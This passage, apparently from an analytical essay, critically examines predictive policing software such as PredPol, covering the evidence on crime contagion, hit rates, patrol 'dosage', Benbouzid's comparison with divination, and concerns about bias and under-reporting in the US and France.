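Mohler came to the opposite conclusion in his own paper. Alex Reinhart, in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), reports that Mohler's full model outperformed both a version with only fixed hotspots and one with only near-repeats. The results may be compatible. Benslimane found that daily updating improved a hotspot map, so a fixed map is easier to beat than the one he used. If so, much of the gain that Mohler credited to contagion came from updating the data regularly, which a crime analyst could do with a spreadsheet.

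Benslimane's result supports Marsan's doubt but is not entirely independent of it. In his acknowledgements, written a year before Marsan's own note, Benslimane thanks Marsan for help with the research.

### How much contagion is there?

Marsan's 1.7% looks odd compared with the figures from other cities. Reinhart and Greenhouse fitted a self-exciting model to 2,892 burglaries that the Pittsburgh police recorded in a year, and their estimate changed each time they added information to the model.

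| Burglary data and model | Estimated branching ratio |
|---|---|
| Chicago, Marsan's best model | 0.017 |
| Los Angeles, the developers' 2011 model | 0.13 |
| Pittsburgh, background from population density only | 0.76 |
| Pittsburgh, background from five local factors | 0.59 |
| Pittsburgh, same factors, with earlier thefts as a further trigger | 0.45 |

Burglary appears some thirty times as contagious in Pittsburgh as in Chicago, which is hard to believe. Reinhart and Greenhouse's simulations suggest that risk factors missing from the model better explain the gap. They generated artificial crimes from two local risk factors and a known amount of contagion, then left one factor out of the model. On average, the model overestimated the branching ratio by 0.18 and the duration of contagion by 70%, because its estimates of contagion included part of the omitted factor's effect.

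The Pittsburgh background rate depended on a few census figures, which leave out most of what makes a street attractive to burglars. Reinhart and Greenhouse warn that their estimates may still be too high. The developers built their background map from the burglaries themselves, and Benbouzid says that Marsan's modelling strategy was much the same. Such a map captures many lasting differences between streets without anyone having to specify them, so fewer burglaries are attributed to contagion. The range in the table therefore probably reflects the choice of background more than the behaviour of burglars.

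This bias also supports Marsan's finding, because leaving out local factors inflates estimates of contagion and so cannot explain why his is so low. Unreported burglaries and an overly detailed background could still have lowered it, and some contagion probably exists. Reinhart and Greenhouse describe simulations in which Shane Johnson gave virtual households unequal risks of burglary. The versions in which each burglary also made the next one more likely matched real data much better than those with unequal risks alone.

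Other work on Chicago finds stronger effects, but over areas too large to guide patrols. *Network Estimation from Point Process Data* (2018) fitted a self-exciting model to burglaries in the city's 77 community areas from 2004 to August 2010, and tested it on the following six and a half years. The model predicted the later burglaries much better than a constant rate for each area, but a constant rate is a very weak baseline over such a long period because it cannot follow any rise or fall. The 2026 paper on fast computation found strong self-influence for burglary within Chicago's 22 police districts. But a district's burglary rate will drift for many reasons over more than two decades, and that drift can look like contagion. Neither result shows that a break-in raises the risk on the next street, which is the effect PredPol's second term was meant to capture.

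### What a low hit rate means

The Markup's 2023 investigation came closer to testing the commercial product because its reporters had the software's actual output. They checked 23,631 predictions it made for the Plainfield, New Jersey, police in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The reporters looked at places that the police had not patrolled, so deterrence does not explain the misses.

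That rate is nearly damning for an officer, who would make more than 200 visits to marked squares for each one that coincided with a reported crime. Any forecast for one small square and one shift will mostly miss, because crime is rare. In a town of 700 squares with a burglary every second day, a square picked at random would have a burglary on 0.07% of days. A method that was right 0.5% of the time would be seven times better than chance and still wrong 199 times out of 200. The Plainfield figure shows that the software delivered far less than the word "prediction" implied. It does not show whether a plain hotspot map would have done better or worse, because that would require scoring such a map on the same squares and days.

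## What police do with a prediction, and why Benbouzid speaks of divination

Police departments bought PredPol although most of the squares it marked stayed free of crime. Benbouzid thinks the hit rate mattered little to them, because they used the squares to organise patrols. An officer can patrol a square properly whether or not a crime was going to happen there.

### Dosage

A marked square first appears in red on the screen. It turns blue when a patrol car passes through, and green when GPS trackers in the cars show that officers have spent enough time there. The dosage is the patrol time inside the marked squares. Benbouzid gives the example of a full dose as 5% of an officer's working day, or 36 minutes of a twelve-hour shift. The colour depends only on the patrol, so a square turns green even if a burglary took place there before officers arrived.

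Benbouzid (2018), in *A quoi les humains tiennent-ils lorsqu’ils délèguent du pouvoir aux machines ?*, quotes a 2015 conference talk by Sean Malinowski, the first Los Angeles police captain to try PredPol. Malinowski's officers first recorded their time in a log. He trusted their figures as long as nobody threatened the officers, but expected them to exaggerate once a superior demanded a set number of minutes. Later they pressed a button on the car's computer instead. GPS would remove the need to trust anyone. It would also count a car that stopped at a traffic light inside a square, which Malinowski thought reasonable, since a suspect does not know why the car is there. By the time of the talk, all patrol cars had locators, but the department was still working on combining their data, and Malinowski spoke of the "dosage meter" in the future tense.

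In the trials of 2011 to 2013, officers logged their own time in the squares, and nobody told them how long to stay. Some patrol units in the Southwest division spent nearly 10,000 minutes there, while others spent fewer than 1,000. A chief who wanted to know who was doing preventive work had good reason to want a tool that measured this time.

Malinowski put the best dose at 70 to 100 hours a week. On days with the program's map, officers in the trials averaged 617 minutes in the squares, or 72 hours a week, so the lower end of his range is about what they were already doing. Mohler and colleagues estimated the effect of patrols with a regression in which every extra minute prevents as much crime as the one before, so it cannot identify a best dose. Malinowski mentioned other studies and said that returns diminish, but he gave no figures for crime.

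Benbouzid also repeats a company claim that patrols are twice as effective when they spend 5% of their time in the program's squares as when they patrol the analysts' hotspots. The 2015 paper contains no 5% figure. Its two estimated effects on crime differ by a factor of 2.1, but the ratio means little because the analysts' effect was not statistically significant. Benbouzid remarks that the police don't much care whether such claims are accurate. His argument doesn't depend on their accuracy either, because a manager can use dosage to supervise officers even if it has no effect on crime.

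### Why chiefs wanted it

In Benbouzid's view, police chiefs manage only their officers' activity, most of which they don't see, and hope it will reduce crime. In the 1990s New York introduced Compstat, a system that made commanders answer for the crime figures in their areas. Some officers falsified the figures to escape the pressure, so managers also wanted something they could count directly. They set quotas for stop-and-frisk, in which officers stop people in the street and pat them down for weapons.

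In 2013 a federal court (Benbouzid calls it a state court) ruled that New York's use of stop-and-frisk was unconstitutional. Stops fell by 97% between 2011, two years before the ruling, and 2016. Benbouzid argues that managers had lost their main instrument and that dosage replaced it, letting them again count what each officer did without requiring anyone to search a passer-by.

This explanation fits the dates only partly. Officers in Los Angeles began patrolling the program's squares in November 2011, well before the ruling and in a city it did not bind. The ruling therefore cannot explain the program's first sales, though it may have helped later ones. William Bratton, who had introduced Compstat in New York and later led the Los Angeles police, presented predictive policing as the next level of Compstat. Neither he nor Malinowski mentions the ruling in the passages Benbouzid quotes.

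The broader claim about management has better support, some of it from France. *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025), by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, describes PAVED, a program that the gendarmerie, the police force for rural areas, used to forecast burglaries and car thefts. Commanders in eleven departments tried it from October 2017 to April 2019. Management researchers who followed 14 officers during the trial found that the officers valued the help with planning more than the forecasts. But the program helped them decide where to send people, while Benbouzid's account of dosage is about checking that those people went.

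A manager who rations patrols must also decide which crimes to prioritize. PredPol supplied a formula for return on investment that put a price on each type of crime. Its competitor HunchLab let departments choose how much weight to give each type, or derive the weights from the cost of each crime or the length of the prison sentence. HunchLab also wanted residents to help set the weights, and by July 2016 one department had agreed to try this.

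### False alarms and wrong squares

Benbouzid draws a general rule from the contrast between a needless evacuation and a wasted patrol: "the robustness of a prediction is inversely proportional to its practical consequences". Following Latour, he uses "robustness" to mean how well a prediction holds up among the people who rely on it, which depends on much more than how often it comes true. Seismologists are reserved because announcing an earthquake would have serious consequences, whereas PredPol's developers could speak freely of predicting crime because little followed from doing so.

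Part of this is sound, and weather forecasters use it as the cost-loss rule. If acting on a warning costs C and may prevent a loss of L, acting pays when its chance of preventing the loss is greater than C/L. Mohler and colleagues put the total cost of a burglary at $6,676. Suppose a patrol visit of 20 minutes, the average in their trials, costs $20 in wages. The visit pays if it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing a burglary. Their estimate of one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes of patrol would make the chance about 2%, if the patrols caused the difference. Evacuating a city costs far more than a patrol visit, so the forecaster has to be much surer.

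But the cost-loss rule sets how much evidence an action needs, and it doesn't imply that people will keep relying on a prediction whose consequences are small. Errors by PredVol, a car-theft forecast built by the French state's data office, would have done about as little harm as errors by PredPol. Police and gendarmes north of Paris tried it for six months in 2016. According to La Quadrature du Net, it mostly confirmed what they already knew, and one user called it a "ridiculous experiment". Its developers removed the forecasts and kept a map of past thefts. Hurricane warnings are a counterexample in the other direction, since they have large consequences, including the evacuation of whole coasts, and people still rely on them. Benbouzid bases his rule on two cases, and the phrase "inversely proportional" makes it sound like a measurement.

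Parkfield, one of Benbouzid's two earthquake examples, is a Californian village on the San Andreas Fault where earthquakes of magnitude 6 had come every 22 years on average. Seismologists expected the next in 1988, but it came in 2004. Bernard (2006), in *Physique de la rupture et prédiction des séismes*, notes that they had the magnitude right and the date wrong by 16 years. The error embarrassed the forecasters, but their forecast had led to a dense network of instruments rather than an evacuation.

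The L'Aquila case in Italy is better evidence that seismologists may have to answer for what they say. It also shows that caution about raising an alarm can have terrible consequences. An earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila in 2009, after months of tremors. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because their statements before the earthquake had reassured people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later.

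A bigger problem is that Benbouzid compares the hardest task in seismology with an easier one in policing. PredPol's model came from the study of aftershocks, which Bernard considers the least difficult earthquakes to predict statistically. The daily number of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, so the tenth day has about a tenth as many as the first. After large earthquakes, the US Geological Survey publishes the probability of aftershocks in a given area and period, and these forecasts don't require anyone to evacuate a city. Seismologists can therefore be quite open about forecasts when the statistics are good and the claim is modest. Marsan is reserved partly because he aims to understand aftershocks rather than forecast them.

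In 2018 Benbouzid instead compared PredPol to early-warning systems that detect the first waves of an earthquake and stop high-speed trains before the stronger ones arrive. Bernard says that these systems can give Mexico City about a minute's notice. Both PredPol and the warning systems call for an immediate response, but an earthquake has already begun when the warning goes out, whereas the predicted crime never happens in most of PredPol's squares.

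### Rules, results and oracles

Everyone finds out whether a predicted earthquake came, but Benbouzid holds that police officers cannot experience a failed prediction in this way. He quotes what Malinowski told him in 2013: "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control." When an officer waits in a square and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have scared a burglar away. Either way, the officer has acted. Officers then use the software to answer the question "What must I do?", and an officer who follows the map has done right. Benbouzid calls this deontological reasoning, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule or duty. He calls Marsan's attitude consequentialist, because Marsan judges a prediction by what would result from announcing it.

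The link with religion comes from two anthropologists. Jane Guyer observed that evangelical preaching and modern economic policy both dwell on the immediate present and the very distant future, and neglect the near future. Joel Robbins added that people need a near future to reason about consequences. When they cannot tell what their acts will lead to, they can still make sure they obey a rule, which he thought helped explain evangelicalism's success. Benbouzid sees something similar in police work. Officers attend to today's squares, hardly anyone can trace the effect of a day's patrols on long-run crime, and police leaders hope the machine will save them. He concludes that predictive machines used in this way contain "an element of divination".

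Robbins's theory fits these cases badly. It implies that people reason from consequences when the world is fairly predictable and from rules when it is not. Marsan studies earthquakes, which are among the hardest things to predict, yet he reasons from consequences, as Benbouzid admits. PredPol makes the world feel more predictable to officers, so according to the theory they should reason from consequences too. Benbouzid can answer that this feeling is an illusion, because officers seldom see what their patrols achieve, but that doesn't explain Marsan's reasoning.

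The people around PredPol did consider results. Malinowski was an author of the field trials, and he looked for the best dosage "in terms of disrupting the crime". The return-on-investment formula is almost purely consequentialist. An officer may be following a rule that a chief chose for its expected results, much as a nurse follows a triage protocol.

Benbouzid anticipates the objection about the trials, replying that they measured only very short-term effects and did not compare the reductions with long-term trends in crime. The trials were also one-off experiments, which cities that use the software do not routinely run. He considers them part of the company's marketing plan, unlike the organised checking of forecasts in seismology's Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability.

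Benbouzid is right about routine use, and a department that never checks its results is in practice just following a rule. His complaint about trends is weaker, because the map was chosen at random each day, so a general fall in crime would have affected the days for both maps equally. The Collaboratory also fits his argument poorly, because seismologists score forecasts there, and he presents scoring as the Californians' habit.

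The trials also show how a police prediction can fail. A single visit to a square can't reveal a failure, but researchers can leave some squares unpatrolled and count the crimes there. In Southwest, the share of crimes inside the program's squares fell from 4.7% to 3.9% on days when officers had the program's map. Mohler and colleagues attribute the drop to the patrols. The difference is only eight crimes, which could easily be chance, but a longer trial of the same kind could settle whether the patrols caused it.

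Benbouzid's 2019 article cites no study of diviners, and Robbins's evangelicals are not diviners, so the last step of the argument, the comparison with divination, needs support from other work. The classic account of divination is the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book on the Azande of central Africa. To learn whether a journey was safe or who had bewitched a relative, the Azande gave poison to a chicken, asked the poison their question, and took the chicken's death or survival as the answer. If events proved the oracle wrong, they blamed bad poison or a broken taboo. Malinowski's remark is somewhat similar, since the officer also gets a definite instruction in an uncertain situation, and one failure does not discredit the method. The sociologist Elena Esposito has drawn a wider parallel between algorithms and ancient divination, since both give answers about particular cases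 without explaining their causes.

"Divination" may describe how some police treated PredPol's forecasts, but it is misleading about how the program made them. A chicken's death has no bearing on the safety of a road, whereas PredPol's squares did contain more crime than squares picked at random.

In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that divination helped the Naskapi hunters of Labrador, who chose where to hunt by reading the cracks in heated caribou bones. He argued that this made their directions more or less random, so the animals could not learn their habits. PredPol lacked this advantage, because its squares hardly changed from one day to the next and a burglar could have learned them.

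### Who pays for a wrong square

A wrong square wastes a few minutes of police time, but it can do more harm to the people inside it. American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and Benbouzid's 2018 paper discusses the law professor Andrew Ferguson's argument that a forecast can help to establish it. Loitering near a house with a sports bag is not suspicious enough to justify a stop, but it might be if burglary is forecast for that street. Another law professor, Christopher Slobogin, would allow a stop only if the person had at least a 30% chance of being involved in a serious crime, a figure he takes from a survey of federal judges. Hardly any square has close to a 30% chance of a crime during a whole shift, and the chance that a particular person standing in it is involved is lower still.

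In France, a source told La Quadrature du Net that gendarmes had shown PAVED's maps to prosecutors to get permission for identity and vehicle checks, and had in some cases searched cars. This is one person's account, passed on by a group that wants predictive policing banned. If it is true, a wrong forecast could lead to a roadside search, even if it had little consequence for the forecaster.

Benbouzid was more worried in 2016 about people whom the patrols would neglect. Suppose that two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 80 in one and 40 in the other. The program would rate the second district half as dangerous. Because police see only the highest-ranked squares, almost none of the squares they see may be in that district. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá that tested this using district reporting rates. Districts where victims reported less crime received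 too few hotspots for their amount of crime, and those where victims reported more received too many. This finding supports the exclusion argument well.

His further claim that discrimination is not the main problem is much less well supported. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed more than five million PredPol predictions from dozens of American jurisdictions. They found that the software marked poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods far more often than white and wealthier ones. Real differences in burglary and car theft may explain some of this gap, though police records alone cannot establish whether they do. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that such neighbourhoods were usually neglected.

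In a 2018 study, PredPol's founders Brantingham and Mohler, with Matthew Valasik, looked for bias in arrests from the Los Angeles trials. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between squares chosen by the program and squares chosen by analysts. Johnson and colleagues point out that the test could detect little. In Foothill, arrests were 1.8 times as frequent with the program's squares as with the analysts', and arrests of Black people were 4.5 times as frequent. Even this gap was not significant, because there were so few arrests of Black people in that division. The study also compares the program with human analysts, so it would miss any bias that both took from the same police records.

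Which danger is greater depends largely on how a crime gets into the records. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so under-reporting matters most for those crimes. Officers discover most drug offences themselves, so patrols produce data that are then used to justify more patrols. Johnson and colleagues summarise a mathematical model of two areas in which all the data come from crimes that officers discover. In the model, if one area has even slightly more crime, the police eventually go only there. PredPol's main targets in Los Angeles were burglary and car crime, which favours Benbouzid's emphasis. The same street can still suffer both harms if residents have given up reporting burglaries and officers keep stopping their sons.

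Some French systems are easier to accuse of discrimination than PredPol, which used only the type, place and time of past crimes. One of them, PAVED, used 15 social indicators, including income, nationality and immigration. When La Quadrature du Net published its report in January 2025, PAVED had been on hold since 2019. Two economists had found that car thefts fell in the trial areas while burglaries did not change significantly, but they could not tell whether the forecasts or the extra patrols caused the fall.

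Place-based prediction has not disappeared. In the United States, SoundThinking, which already owned HunchLab, took over most of PredPol's business in 2023. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still treated predictive policing as a current and much-debated strategy. In France, the company Edicia says it has sold its Smart Police platform to more than 350 municipal forces. Officers use it to write reports and fines on their phones, and commanders use it to track officers on a map. The platform also has a module that forecasts risk by neighbourhood for the next day or two. La Quadrature du Net asked 15 times for official documents about the platform and could not confirm that any force used the forecasts. The reply from Nice implied that the city had never switched them on.
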